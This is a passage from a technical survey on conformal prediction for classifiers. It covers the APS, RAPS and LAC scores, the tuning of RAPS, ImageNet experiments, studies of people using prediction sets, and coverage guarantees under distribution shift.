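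In practice, each rule gets its own threshold from its own calibration scores. For the same calibration examples and the same draws of u, the RAPS threshold is never lower than the APS threshold, because the penalty can only raise a score. RAPS shortens the long sets and lengthens some of the short ones. Suppose calibration gives thresholds of 0.96 for APS and 0.98 for RAPS. The RAPS set for this image then grows to three labels, still one fewer than the APS set. For an easier image with probabilities 0.90, 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, APS returns one label and RAPS returns two.

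Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), whose Python library *TorchCP* implements all three scores, recommend LAC for the smallest sets, APS for approximating conditional coverage, and RAPS for sets that are smaller and more stable than those of APS.

### Randomization

A set can't include part of a label, so coverage rises in jumps as labels are added. Suppose that for some image, sets of k−1 labels would contain the true label 89% of the time and sets of k labels 91% of the time. No fixed size gives 90% coverage, but choosing between the two with a fair coin toss does. The random u is used to make this choice with the odds needed to reach the target. It affects at most one label, the one at the boundary between the higher-ranked labels that are always included and the lower-ranked ones that are always left out. It also breaks ties between scores, so the upper bound on coverage holds. The drawback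 is that the same image can get different sets on different runs.

A user who wants the same set every time can fix u at 1 or 0. With u = 1, a label enters only if the total probability of that label and those ranked above it is at most q. With u = 0, a label enters if the total for the labels above it is at most q, so the set includes the label that crosses the threshold. The results below are for the easy and hard images described earlier, with correct probabilities and a large calibration set.

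| Rule | Threshold | Easy images: labels, coverage | Hard images: labels, coverage | Average size | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 0.75 | 1, 98% | 2, 60% | 1.20 | 90.4% |
| APS, random u | 0.90 | 0.92, 90% | 3.83, 90% | 1.50 | 90% |
| APS, u = 1 | 0.98 | 1, 98% | 4, 92% | 1.60 | 96.8% |
| APS, u = 0 | 0.35 | 1, 98% | 2, 60% | 1.20 | 90.4% |

With u = 1, a correct and confident prediction gets a high score, here 0.98. Because easy images are common, their scores raise the threshold, and hard images then need sets that hold almost all of the probability. With u = 0, the same predictions score zero and lower the threshold to 0.35. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates analyse the u = 0 version and show that, with correct probabilities, it guarantees conditional coverage only at the level of the threshold. Here the guarantee is 35%, and the actual coverage for hard images is 60%.

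Part of the excess coverage with u = 1 occurs because all easy images in the example have exactly the same score. Real probabilities vary, which removes the ties, but setting u = 1 still tends to raise the threshold. Maneriker and colleagues found that randomized APS gave consistently smaller prediction sets than the u = 1 version across their datasets, most clearly on those with many classes, and they recommend it as the default.

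Calibration and prediction should use the same convention. In the example, calibrating with random u gives a threshold of 0.90. If prediction then uses u = 1, the top label of every easy image scores 0.98, so every easy image gets an empty set and overall coverage falls to 16%. The opposite mismatch preserves the coverage guarantee but makes sets larger than necessary. In their tutorial, Angelopoulos and Bates calibrate with u = 1 and then include the crossing label in the set, though their sample code leaves it out. Including it can only raise coverage, because the larger set contains the one that the proof covers. For the five-label image at a threshold of 0.96, APS would return all five labels instead of four, and RAPS three instead of two.

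### Empty sets

If a classifier is right 95% of the time, sets containing only its top label include the true label 95% of the time. To bring coverage down to 90%, a method has to return an empty set for some inputs. Romano and colleagues give an example with a 50% coverage target and a top label with probability 0.6, where the ideal randomized set is empty one time in six.

LAC and APS return empty sets in opposite circumstances. LAC does so when no label reaches the cutoff, which happens on inputs where the classifier is unsure. APS does so when u·π for the top label exceeds the threshold, which can only happen when that label's probability is above the threshold. In the example, randomized APS gives an empty set to 8% of the easy images and to none of the hard ones. An empty APS set is not a sign that the input fits no known class.

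RAPS with k_reg of at least 1 behaves like APS here, except that its threshold can exceed 1. When it does, no set is empty, because the top label's score is at most 1.

The simplest remedy is to return the top label whenever the set would be empty. The lower bound on coverage still holds, but coverage rises above the target. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, a 2026 paper on predicting molecular properties, measures this on a two-class task with a random split and a 90% target. APS coverage was 90.6% with empty sets allowed and 93.0% without them. Only 2.6% of the sets had been empty, so the 2.4-point gain means the forced top label was nearly always correct. Coverage of the rarer class rose only from 77.1% to 78.7%.

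Sadinle and colleagues treat empty sets as a sign that the classes are easy to separate at the requested level, so the user could choose a stricter one. They show that filling empty sets with a single label makes the average size exceed the best possible by at most the share of sets that were empty. Their alternative gradually lowers the cutoffs, adding as few labels as possible at each stage, until no input has an empty set. It is slower, but it can return two labels for an ambiguous input, where filling the empty set with one label would hide the ambiguity.

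By default, the RAPS code uses randomization and does not allow empty sets, according to *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* (2022). Comparisons with other methods need to state this setting, since coverage above the target may come from the labels added to avoid empty sets.

### RAPS and the best fixed-size rule

A much simpler method returns the k most probable labels for every input. Calibration sets k to k\*, the smallest number for which the top k\* labels contain the true label in at least m = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ of the n calibration examples. APS sets are often larger than k\* on average, even though APS is meant to improve on a fixed size. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that RAPS with λ = 1 and any k_reg up to k\* always returns a subset of the top k\* labels, so its sets never have more than k\* labels.

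The proof bounds the threshold from above and then shows that the label at rank k\*+1 cannot get under it.

1. At least m calibration examples have a true label at rank k\* or better. For each of them, the first two terms of the score total at most 1 and the penalty is at most k\* − k_reg. Their scores are therefore at most 1 + k\* − k_reg.
2. The threshold q is the m-th smallest score, so q is also at most 1 + k\* − k_reg.
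3. For a new input, the label at rank k\*+1 has a penalty of exactly k\* + 1 − k_reg, which is already at least q. The probability of the labels above it is positive, so its score is strictly greater than q and it stays out. Labels further down have higher scores still.

Suppose the true label is in the top three for 890 of 1,000 calibration examples and in the top four for 905. At α = 0.1, m is 901, so k\* = 4. With k_reg = 2 and λ = 1, those 905 examples have scores of at most 3, so the threshold, which is the 901st smallest score, is also at most 3. The fifth label's penalty alone is 3, so its total score is above the threshold and the prediction set excludes it.

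The same argument works for smaller penalties. For any λ and any k_reg up to k\*, a label whose rank is at least k\* + 1/λ can never enter the set. A set therefore has at most k\* + 9 labels with λ = 0.1, and at most k\* + 99 with λ = 0.01. With λ = 0.001 and 1,000 labels, the bound is useless, although the penalty may still shorten typical sets.

The proof compares RAPS with a rule that always returns k\* labels. It does not show that RAPS beats a randomized rule that returns either k\*−1 or k\* labels to reach exactly 90% coverage, which has a slightly smaller average size. The proof also covers only the set defined by the score formula. The deterministic version, which adds the label that crosses the threshold, can contain k\* + 1 labels.

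The condition on k_reg involves k\*, which depends on the calibration data, but k_reg must be fixed before calibration. Setting k_reg = 1 always meets the condition. If a user picks a k_reg larger than k\*, the sets still contain at most k_reg labels, because the threshold is then at most 1 and every label beyond k_reg has a penalty of at least 1.

### Choosing k_reg and λ

Any fixed values of k_reg and λ give valid coverage, so the choice affects only the size of the sets and how coverage varies between inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose them with tuning data, which are labelled examples separate from the training and calibration data. They find the rank of each tuning example's true label and set k_reg, as an estimate of k\*, to the ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these ranks, where m is now the number of tuning examples. (The pseudocode has "largest" here too.) They then run RAPS on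 the same tuning data with λ set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and keep the value that gives the smallest average set size. A user who cares more about even coverage can choose λ by that criterion instead, which leads to much lighter penalties.

The RAPS paper describes about 1,000 tuning examples as sufficient because the method is "fairly insensitive" to k_reg, but that holds only near k\*. In the paper's own grid for one ImageNet classifier, at λ = 0.2, the average set has 2.1 labels with k_reg = 1, 2.6 with k_reg = 5 and 6.9 with k_reg = 50. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) also found RAPS much more sensitive to k_reg than to λ in its experiments. A large k_reg exempts many labels from the penalty, and no value of λ can make up for that.

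Later work often tunes λ and k_reg together. *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (2025) sets aside 40% of the calibration data for tuning and tries sixteen combinations, with λ between 0.001 and 1 and k_reg between 1 and 50. When each group of inputs or labels has its own threshold, the experiments in *Beyond Procedure* (2026) use the same λ and k_reg for all groups, so that only the calibration data has to be divided among them, not the tuning data.

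Choosing the values on the calibration set would save data, but the score would then depend on the calibration examples. As with any choice based on the calibration scores, the coverage proof would no longer apply, and the sets would tend to contain the true label less often than intended.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, bound the loss. For independent examples, n of them used for both purposes, and G combinations of λ and k_reg, the extra coverage error is at most

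√(ln(2G)/(2n)) + 1/√(2n·ln(2G)).

With sixteen combinations, the bound on the loss of coverage is 5.4 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.7 for 10,000. They acknowledge that the bound is loose, and the losses they measured were much smaller. With 1,000 examples from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, tuning RAPS on the calibration data made no significant difference to coverage. They conclude that RAPS does not need separate tuning data.

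That is reasonable advice when data are scarce. Giving up 400 of 1,000 calibration examples raises the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets from 0.95 to 1.22 points, which may well be worse than the bias from a small grid. But reusing the examples for tuning gives up the exact guarantee, and the bias grows with the number of quantities tuned. Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of rescaling a classifier's outputs before the softmax, reusing 5,000 calibration examples on ImageNet. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, lowered coverage by 0.04 points, while vector scaling, which fits two numbers per class, lowered it by 6.63 points.

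Angelopoulos and colleagues apply temperature scaling on the calibration set before running RAPS, which departs slightly from the conditions of their theorem. The measured effect is negligible, and fitting the temperature on the tuning data instead removes it. A user with no data to spare for tuning can fix λ and k_reg in advance, for example at 0.01 and 1, which keeps the guarantee exact but may make the sets larger than necessary.

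## How RAPS behaves: set size against adaptiveness

On ImageNet, RAPS produces much smaller prediction sets than APS, and LAC produces even smaller ones. Researchers disagree about how much coverage on hard images is worth giving up for smaller sets.

### The 2020 ImageNet experiment

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested RAPS with nine pretrained ImageNet classifiers with accuracies from 69% to 79%. They set α = 0.1 and, in each of 100 trials, randomly drew 20,000 validation images for calibration and another 20,000 for testing. They applied temperature scaling first and tuned k_reg and λ on separate images to make the sets small. The fixed-size baseline is the randomized rule that returns either k\*−1 or k\* labels. The table gives the average number of labels for four of the nine classifiers.

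| Classifier | Accuracy | Naive rule | APS | Fixed size | RAPS | LAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 17.1 | 19.7 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 9.78 | 10.4 | 2.63 | 2.11 | 1.76 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 15.5 | 16.2 | 5.72 | 4.43 | 3.64 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 75.4 | 89.1 | 6.30 | 5.32 | 4.06 |

The LAC figures come from a repeat of the experiment, in which the RAPS averages differed from those given here by at most 0.08. Every calibrated method covered 90% of the test images, while the naive rule covered between 88.5% and 89.6%.

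RAPS sets were 16% to 25% smaller than the fixed-size sets on all nine classifiers, which does not follow from the k\* proof. At 95% coverage with ResNet-152, the average set had 22.5 labels for APS, 6.36 for the fixed-size method and 4.40 for RAPS.

LAC sets were 15% to 23% smaller than RAPS sets, again on all nine classifiers, so LAC is the better choice for a user who cares only about average size. The reason to use RAPS is its adaptiveness, and the strength of that reason depends on how one measures adaptiveness.

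### Size-stratified coverage violation

Angelopoulos and colleagues group the test images by the size of their prediction sets: 0–1, 2–3, 4–10, 11–100 and 101–1,000 labels. The size-stratified coverage violation is the largest gap between any group's coverage and 1 − α. If coverage is 1 − α at every input, it is also 1 − α in any group of inputs, so a large violation is evidence against conditional coverage.

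With ResNet-152 and α = 0.1, the median violation over ten trials was 0.039 for RAPS, 0.067 for APS and 0.156 for LAC, meaning that coverage in LAC's worst group was 15.6 points away from 90%. RAPS had the smallest violation and LAC the largest on all nine classifiers.

RAPS achieved this result with different settings from those that gave an average of 2.11 labels. For the adaptiveness test, Angelopoulos and colleagues chose λ from values between 0.00001 and 0.002 to minimise the violation. At λ = 0.001, RAPS sets for ResNet-152 average about seven labels, more than three times as many as in the size comparison.

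A heavy penalty makes coverage uneven across set sizes. With k_reg = 5 and λ = 1, about 30% of images received sets of four to six labels, and only 83% of those sets contained the true label. With λ = 0.1, sets of seven to ten labels had 71% coverage. APS shows the opposite pattern, with 97% coverage for sets of more than 100 labels and 88% for sets of at most one. A large set from a heavily penalised RAPS therefore suggests that the image is hard and that the set is less reliable than its nominal 90%.

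The measure has two weaknesses. First, the fixed-size rule for ResNet-152 has a violation close to zero although it doesn't adapt at all, because it returns two or three labels for every image and so puts all the images in one group. Second, randomization distorts the measure. If the correct probabilities for an image are 0.85 and 0.15 and the APS threshold is 0.90, the set contains both labels a third of the time and has 100% coverage. Otherwise it contains only the top label and has 85% coverage. Overall coverage for this image is 90%, yet both groups appear to deviate from it.

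### Which images lose coverage

Angelopoulos and colleagues also grouped the 20,000 test images by the rank that ResNet-152 gave the true label. The table shows the coverage in each group, with k_reg = 5 for RAPS.

| Rank of true label | Images | APS (λ = 0) | RAPS, λ = 0.1 | RAPS, λ = 1 | LAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,668 | 95% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| 2–3 | 2,578 | 78% | 84% | 86% | 81% |
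| 4–6 | 717 | 68% | 71% | 64% | 23% |
| 7–10 | 334 | 63% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–100 | 622 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 101–1,000 | 81 | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 makes the sets cover the true label for about 570 fewer images where it ranks seventh or lower, and about 30 fewer where it ranks fourth to sixth. The higher threshold adds coverage for about 470 images where the true label ranks first and about 210 where it ranks second or third. (The totals differ slightly because the percentages are rounded.) Hard images are rare, so a three-point gain in coverage on the easiest group offsets most of the loss.

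The 470 recovered images had empty sets before, because an APS or RAPS set misses a top-ranked true label only when it is empty. At λ = 1, fewer images with a top-ranked true label have empty sets, but the average set for these images still shrinks from 5.2 labels to 2.0 because the very large sets disappear.

Low coverage of images whose true label is ranked low does not by itself prove that conditional coverage fails. If the correct probabilities for some kind of image are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, a set with the first two labels covers 95% of such images but none of those whose true label is the third. The 83% coverage for sets of four to six labels is better evidence of a failure, because these images are grouped by set size, which the user can see before knowing the true label.

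### What the sets should aim for

Prediction sets are most often compared by average size. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* gives this measure a theoretical basis by proving that the sizes of conformal sets yield an upper bound on the label's conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. But average size favours methods such as LAC that concentrate their misses on hard inputs.

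APS aims for conditional coverage instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that this is a poor target when the best possible classifier would be highly accurate. Most photographs show one recognisable object, so an ideal model would give the true label a probability of 1. To cover each image exactly 90% of the time, it would have to return the right label nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise. Only a perfect classifier could do this, and APS with a real classifier falls far short. Angelopoulos and colleagues propose requiring correct coverage at every set size.

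This argument holds if the target is exactly 90% coverage at every input. The usual requirement, though, is at least 90%, and an ideal model meets it by always returning its single label, with no empty sets. The proposed replacement is also weaker than it looks, since the fixed-size rule nearly satisfies it. Still, Angelopoulos and colleagues are right that APS meets neither standard on ImageNet, and that a light penalty brings coverage at different set sizes closer together.

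In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) consider larger sets preferable to smaller ones for critical decisions, up to a point, if coverage becomes more even across classes.

The right balance depends partly on who reads the sets. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, simulate an expert who recognises the true label whenever the set contains it, and a guesser who picks a label from the set at random. With ten labels and 95% coverage, the expert is right 95% of the time and the guesser 9.5%. With two labels and 80% coverage, the expert is right 80% of the time and the guesser 40%. A specialist checking a list of diagnoses is closer to the expert, and so benefits much more from coverage than from short sets.

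### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs, called logits, by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, which corrects the overconfidence of most networks. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, found that this correction makes APS and RAPS sets larger, even though it improves the probabilities.

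They also measured coverage for each class and averaged the deviation from 90% over the 5% of classes where it was largest. The results below are for ResNet-152 on ImageNet, where the best temperature was 1.23.

| Method | Average size before | Average size after | Worst-class deviation before | Worst-class deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 1.95 | 1.92 | 23.1 points | 23.9 points |
| APS | 6.34 | 11.1 | 16.0 points | 13.8 points |
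| RAPS | 2.71 | 4.30 | 17.6 points | 15.2 points |

With about 40 test images per class, sampling noise alone would produce a deviation of roughly 11 points, so APS and RAPS achieved a large share of the possible improvement.

Dabah and Tirer prove that a higher temperature lowers the running totals of every image, so the threshold falls too. The sets still grow because confident images usually lose more of their total than the hard images that determine the threshold. Suppose a hard calibration image has probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 and its true label ranks third. With u fixed at 1, its score is 0.85, and suppose this is the threshold. A new image with probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 then gets one label. At T = 2, the hard image's score drops to 0.74. If it still sets the threshold, the new image gets two labels, because its top label has 0.51 and its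 top two together have 0.69.

In their 2020 experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied temperature scaling before every method, which probably added several labels to the 10.4 they report for APS with ResNet-152. Without it, RAPS would still have produced smaller sets than APS, but the difference would have been smaller.

Dabah and Tirer suggest using one temperature for the confidence figures that users see and another for the conformal scores. A lower score temperature gives smaller sets but less even class coverage. Set size and class coverage can be estimated at a range of score temperatures on the labelled data used to fit the first temperature, without using the conformal calibration set. In their experiments, none of the three methods was best on both set size and class coverage.

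Fillioux and colleagues saw a similar pattern with CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. On ImageNet, the average class deviation of APS was 5.67 points at the best-calibrated temperature, close to its minimum of 5.61 across all temperatures. The deviation of RAPS was 7.01 points at the best-calibrated temperature and fell to 6.42 at higher temperatures. The APS sets grew steadily as the temperature rose.

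### Newer scores

SAPS, a 2023 variant of RAPS, discards the value of every probability except the largest, so the unreliable small values don't affect the set. The top label's score is a random fraction of its probability, and every other label's score is the top probability plus a penalty that grows with rank.

Other scores measure distances. One measures how far the network's output for an image, or an internal representation of the image, is from the average for each class. Another, the fast gradient score, estimates how far the internal representation would have to move before the network predicted the candidate label. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (Boman, 2026) compared these scores with APS, RAPS and SAPS on three data sets and four networks. The figures below are set sizes averaged over target error rates from 0.1% up to the classifier's own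 error rate, so they give weight to very strict targets.

| Score | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 15.5 | 25.8 | 6.71 | 1.19 |
| RAPS | 9.92 | 11.4 | 4.92 | 1.35 |
| SAPS | 9.60 | 11.1 | 4.75 | 1.26 |
| Distance to class average | 8.53 | 6.88 | 2.78 | 1.08 |
| Fast gradient | 7.64 | 8.39 | 4.25 | 1.12 |

RAPS no longer gives the smallest sets. SAPS gave slightly smaller sets throughout, and the distance-based scores often gave much smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, even plain APS gave smaller sets than RAPS. The ranking also depended on the network's architecture, so a result for one network may not hold for another.

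Boman used λ = 0.2 and k_reg = 1 everywhere instead of tuning RAPS for each data set, so the comparison calls for some caution. It also doesn't measure how evenly the scores cover different images, so a small set here may have the same drawback as a small LAC set. The APS figures come from fixing u at 0.001. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, this gave 15.5 labels, compared with 20.9 for random u, but a u near zero also weakens conditional coverage.

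The score based on distance to a class average is not fixed before calibration, because Boman computes the averages from the calibration images. Boman leaves each calibration image out of its own class average, which should keep the error small, but only averages from separate data would make the guarantee exact.

*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing scores and adds information that the softmax discards. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't reflect the overall level of the logits, which tends to be higher for familiar inputs. The paper summarises this level in one number, the free energy. In one example, a network gave two CIFAR-100 images top probabilities of 1.000 and 0.998, although the true label ranked first for one and 27th for the other.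 Their negative free energies were 32.5 and 14.1, respectively.

Their method multiplies each score by a factor that increases with the negative free energy. This amounts to giving each image its own threshold, lower for familiar images and higher for unfamiliar ones. The factor depends only on the image and the trained network, so the marginal guarantee still holds. On CIFAR-100, the average RAPS set contained 3.13 labels at 90% coverage with or without the factor. At 95% the factor reduced the average from 8.17 to 6.18, and at 99% from 30.9 to 23.6.

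Without the factor, RAPS sets were larger than APS sets at these stricter levels, with 8.17 labels against 6.91 at 95% and 30.9 against 25.8 at 99%. This is probably because a rank penalty pulls all sets towards a similar size. When the target requires covering true labels that rank 30th, that size has to be large even for easy images.

### Vision-language models and rare classes

Many applications of CLIP have no training set of their own and only a small calibration set. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026), in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, used 1,000 calibration images for each of nine data sets. One of these, SUN397, has 397 types of scene, so there are only about 2.5 images per class, too few to set a separate threshold for each. They instead gave more weight to calibration images that resemble the image being classified.

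Weighting by CLIP's own similarity measure did not help and sometimes made the sets larger. Applying a tuned curve to the similarities made the sets smaller than those of a plain rank-based score on all nine data sets for three of four CLIP versions. Some gains were modest, such as a drop in the average APS set from 18.11 to 17.43 labels on a data set of aircraft types. The average deviation of class coverage from the target hardly changed for any score, so the smaller sets were no fairer across classes.

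Rare classes sharpen the conflict between set size and coverage. Boman reduced ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 to a tenth of their usual frequency, then calibrated every class separately at α = 0.1. Each rare class accounted for about 0.1% of the images but appeared in 12.6% of the RAPS sets and 24.4% of the APS sets. With about ten calibration images per rare class, a single badly classified image can put that class into thousands of sets. Using the distance to the class average instead lowered the figure to 6.8%, still about 65 times the true frequency.

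Ding and colleagues instead change the score, dividing each label's probability by its class frequency, and keep a single threshold. In their simulations, this raised decision accuracy on the worst-served classes and lowered it only slightly on the best-served ones.

### People using prediction sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a pre-registered randomized trial with RAPS sets. The 450 participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in Reddit comments or types of named entity in sentences, choosing from 10 or 20 labels. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw a RAPS set. The researchers matched the coverage of the top-three and RAPS sets, so that any difference in results would not come from one containing the answer more often.

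People given RAPS sets were more accurate than people given top-three sets on all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with RAPS sets and 55.4% with top-three sets. Neither kind of set consistently made people faster. RAPS sets were shorter on average, at 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and their length varied with difficulty, so the higher accuracy could come from the shorter sets, the signal of uncertainty, or both.

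A follow-up experiment suggests that short sets matter. When a less well-tuned RAPS raised the average set size on the emotion task from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about equally well on sets of a given size in both versions, but the less well-tuned version produced fewer single-label sets, where they did best.

The model was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, much more often than the people it assisted, and it beat them on named entities too. On photographs, which participants saw for only 0.22 seconds, assisted people beat the model. But they did worse than unassisted people on several classes that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries. A model's uneven accuracy can therefore carry over to the people who use its sets.

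Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable result with 600 participants in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Each person labelled 16 ImageNet images with no help, with the model's top label, with its top ten labels, or with a RAPS set at 95% coverage. The top-label and top-ten displays also showed the model's probabilities. On ordinary images, people with RAPS sets were no more accurate than people with the other two displays, and sometimes less accurate. RAPS sets helped on artificially corrupted images, especially when the sets were short.

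Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 possible labels, and one in six of the RAPS sets for their ordinary images had more than 15 labels. They also balanced short and long sets within each person's images, so participants saw more long sets than an ordinary user would. The competing displays were also stronger, since the classifier's top label was right 82.5% of the time and came with a fairly reliable probability.

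*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined. A doctor weighing a biopsy against waiting needs to know how likely each diagnosis is, but neither a set containing "harmless mole" and "melanoma" nor the 90% coverage figure gives those probabilities.

One way around the problem is to let people choose only from the set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez that compared people restricted in this way with people who could choose any of 16 labels. The restricted group tended to be more accurate when the model was well calibrated. However, people restricted to the set are certain to be wrong when it omits the correct label, so the restriction suits tasks where people rarely recognise a correct answer that the model has left out.

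## When deployment data differ from calibration data

All the guarantees so far assume that new examples are exchangeable with the calibration examples. This assumption often fails in deployment, for example when a model calibrated on photographs is given sketches, or when patients come from a different hospital. CQR and RAPS still return sets that look normal, but those sets can contain the true answer far less often than the user asked for.

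### Where the rank argument fails

The coverage proof relies on the new score being equally likely to take any of the n+1 positions in the sorted list. Without exchangeability, this no longer follows. If new examples tend to have higher scores than the calibration examples, the new score exceeds the threshold too often and coverage falls below the target. If they tend to have lower scores, coverage rises above the target and the sets are larger than necessary.

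In the earlier example, half the houses were easy to value, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half were hard, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 50. The threshold for 90% coverage was 40. If the user then applies the model in a district where 80% of the houses are hard, that threshold still covers all the easy houses and 80% of the hard ones, but overall coverage falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84%.

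This loss is at most the total variation distance between the two score distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the limit holds because the lost coverage is itself a difference between the probabilities of one event, "the score is at most q". In the two districts, the largest difference is for errors of at most 10, which make up 60% of the errors in the calibration data and 36% in the new district, so the distance is 0.24. The bound therefore guarantees at least 66% coverage, and the actual figure is 84%. With a 60% target, the threshold would have been 10 and coverage would have fallen by the full 24 points.

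Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound that allows dependent examples and a different distribution for each one. Write S for the list of n+1 scores with the new score last, and Sⁱ for the same list after the new score and the i-th calibration score have swapped places. Then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n+1)) × Σᵢ d(S, Sⁱ),

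where d is the total variation distance and the sum runs over the n calibration examples. The proof for the ordinary recipe has three steps.

1. Call a score extreme if it is above the k-th smallest of all n+1 scores, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. At most a fraction α of the scores can be extreme, whatever the data, and the set misses the true answer exactly when the new score is extreme.
2. Swapping the new score with the i-th one changes the probability that the last score is extreme by at most d(S, Sⁱ). After the swap, the last score is the i-th calibration score. The new score is therefore extreme with at most the probability that the i-th score is extreme, plus d(S, Sⁱ).
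3. Average this inequality over all n+1 positions, counting a distance of zero for the new score itself. By step 1, the probabilities of being extreme average at most α, so the chance of a miss is at most α plus the average distance.

If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the bound reduces to the original guarantee. For independent examples, d(S, Sⁱ) is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the two scores. In the house example, 2d − d² is 0.42, so the general bound guarantees only 48% coverage.

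The bound depends on the scores, so a change in features that the model ignores does not lower the coverage guarantee. Any loss of coverage adds to α, so it matters more at strict targets. Losing two percentage points at a 99% target triples the error rate, from 1% to 3%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller. If rounding makes every calibration score an even number of dollars and every new score an odd one, the total variation distance is 1 and the older bound is useless, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can be close to zero.

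These bounds explain why small departures from exchangeability can lower coverage only slightly, but they rarely certify coverage in practice. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* notes that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing both densities.

### A changed mix of inputs

In the house example, only the mix of easy and hard houses changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the distribution of X changes, but the distribution of Y at each X stays the same. In 2019, Tibshirani, Barber and others showed how to restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration scores.

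1. For each input x, find the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how many times more common x is at deployment than in the calibration data.
2. Give each calibration score the weight w(Xᵢ), and put the new input's own weight, w(X), on an infinite score. Divide all the weights by their total.
3. Go up the sorted scores until the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α, and use the score at that point as the threshold.

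In the new district, hard houses have a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and easy ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With a large calibration set, the weighted threshold is 43.75, which covers all the easy houses and 87.5% of the hard ones, or 90% overall.

The method assumes that the distribution of Y given X has not changed, that the calibration data include every kind of input that occurs at deployment, and that the user knows the ratio. Users usually estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs, which requires no labels from the new data. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, its weight is proportional to p/(1−p). Barber and colleagues point out that errors in these weights can reduce coverage even when the distribution has not shifted.

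*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested this remedy with CQR on seven engineering data sets at a 95% target, using an ensemble of decision trees as the quantile model. In the moderate shift, deployment examples clustered at one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlapped the training data. In the severe shift, values went beyond the training range in five data sets, and the other two had a new operating regime.

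| Shift | CQR coverage | Weighted CQR: coverage of finite intervals | Weighted CQR: share of infinite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 5% |
| Moderate | 91% | 95% | 22% |
| Severe | 56% | 88% | 85% |

Under the moderate shift, plain CQR's coverage was only 83% in its worst subgroup. Weighting corrected most of this but made some intervals infinite, which happens when the new input carries more than 5% of the total weight. Infinite intervals were common when calibration sets were small. On a data set about yacht hulls, the weighted calibration set was equivalent to only about seven equally weighted examples, and 76% of the intervals were infinite. Using the exact likelihood ratios did not help, so the cause was a shortage of comparable calibration data, not errors in the weights.

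Weighting cannot produce useful intervals for inputs unlike anything in the calibration data. Lawal and colleagues trained models of heating demand on simulated buildings with glazing of up to 25% and tested them at 40%. Beyond their training range, decision trees keep predicting the value they learned at its edge. On average, CQR's model predicted 22.8 kWh/m² when the true figure was 25.4, and only 4% of its intervals contained the true value. Weighted CQR correctly returned only infinite intervals there. On concrete strength, it gave finite intervals for 3% of the severely shifted points, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

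Tuning on the original data doesn't protect against a severe shift. Improvements in validation scores correlated with improvements on unshifted test data (0.33) and moderately shifted test data (0.40), but barely with improvements on severely shifted data (0.04).

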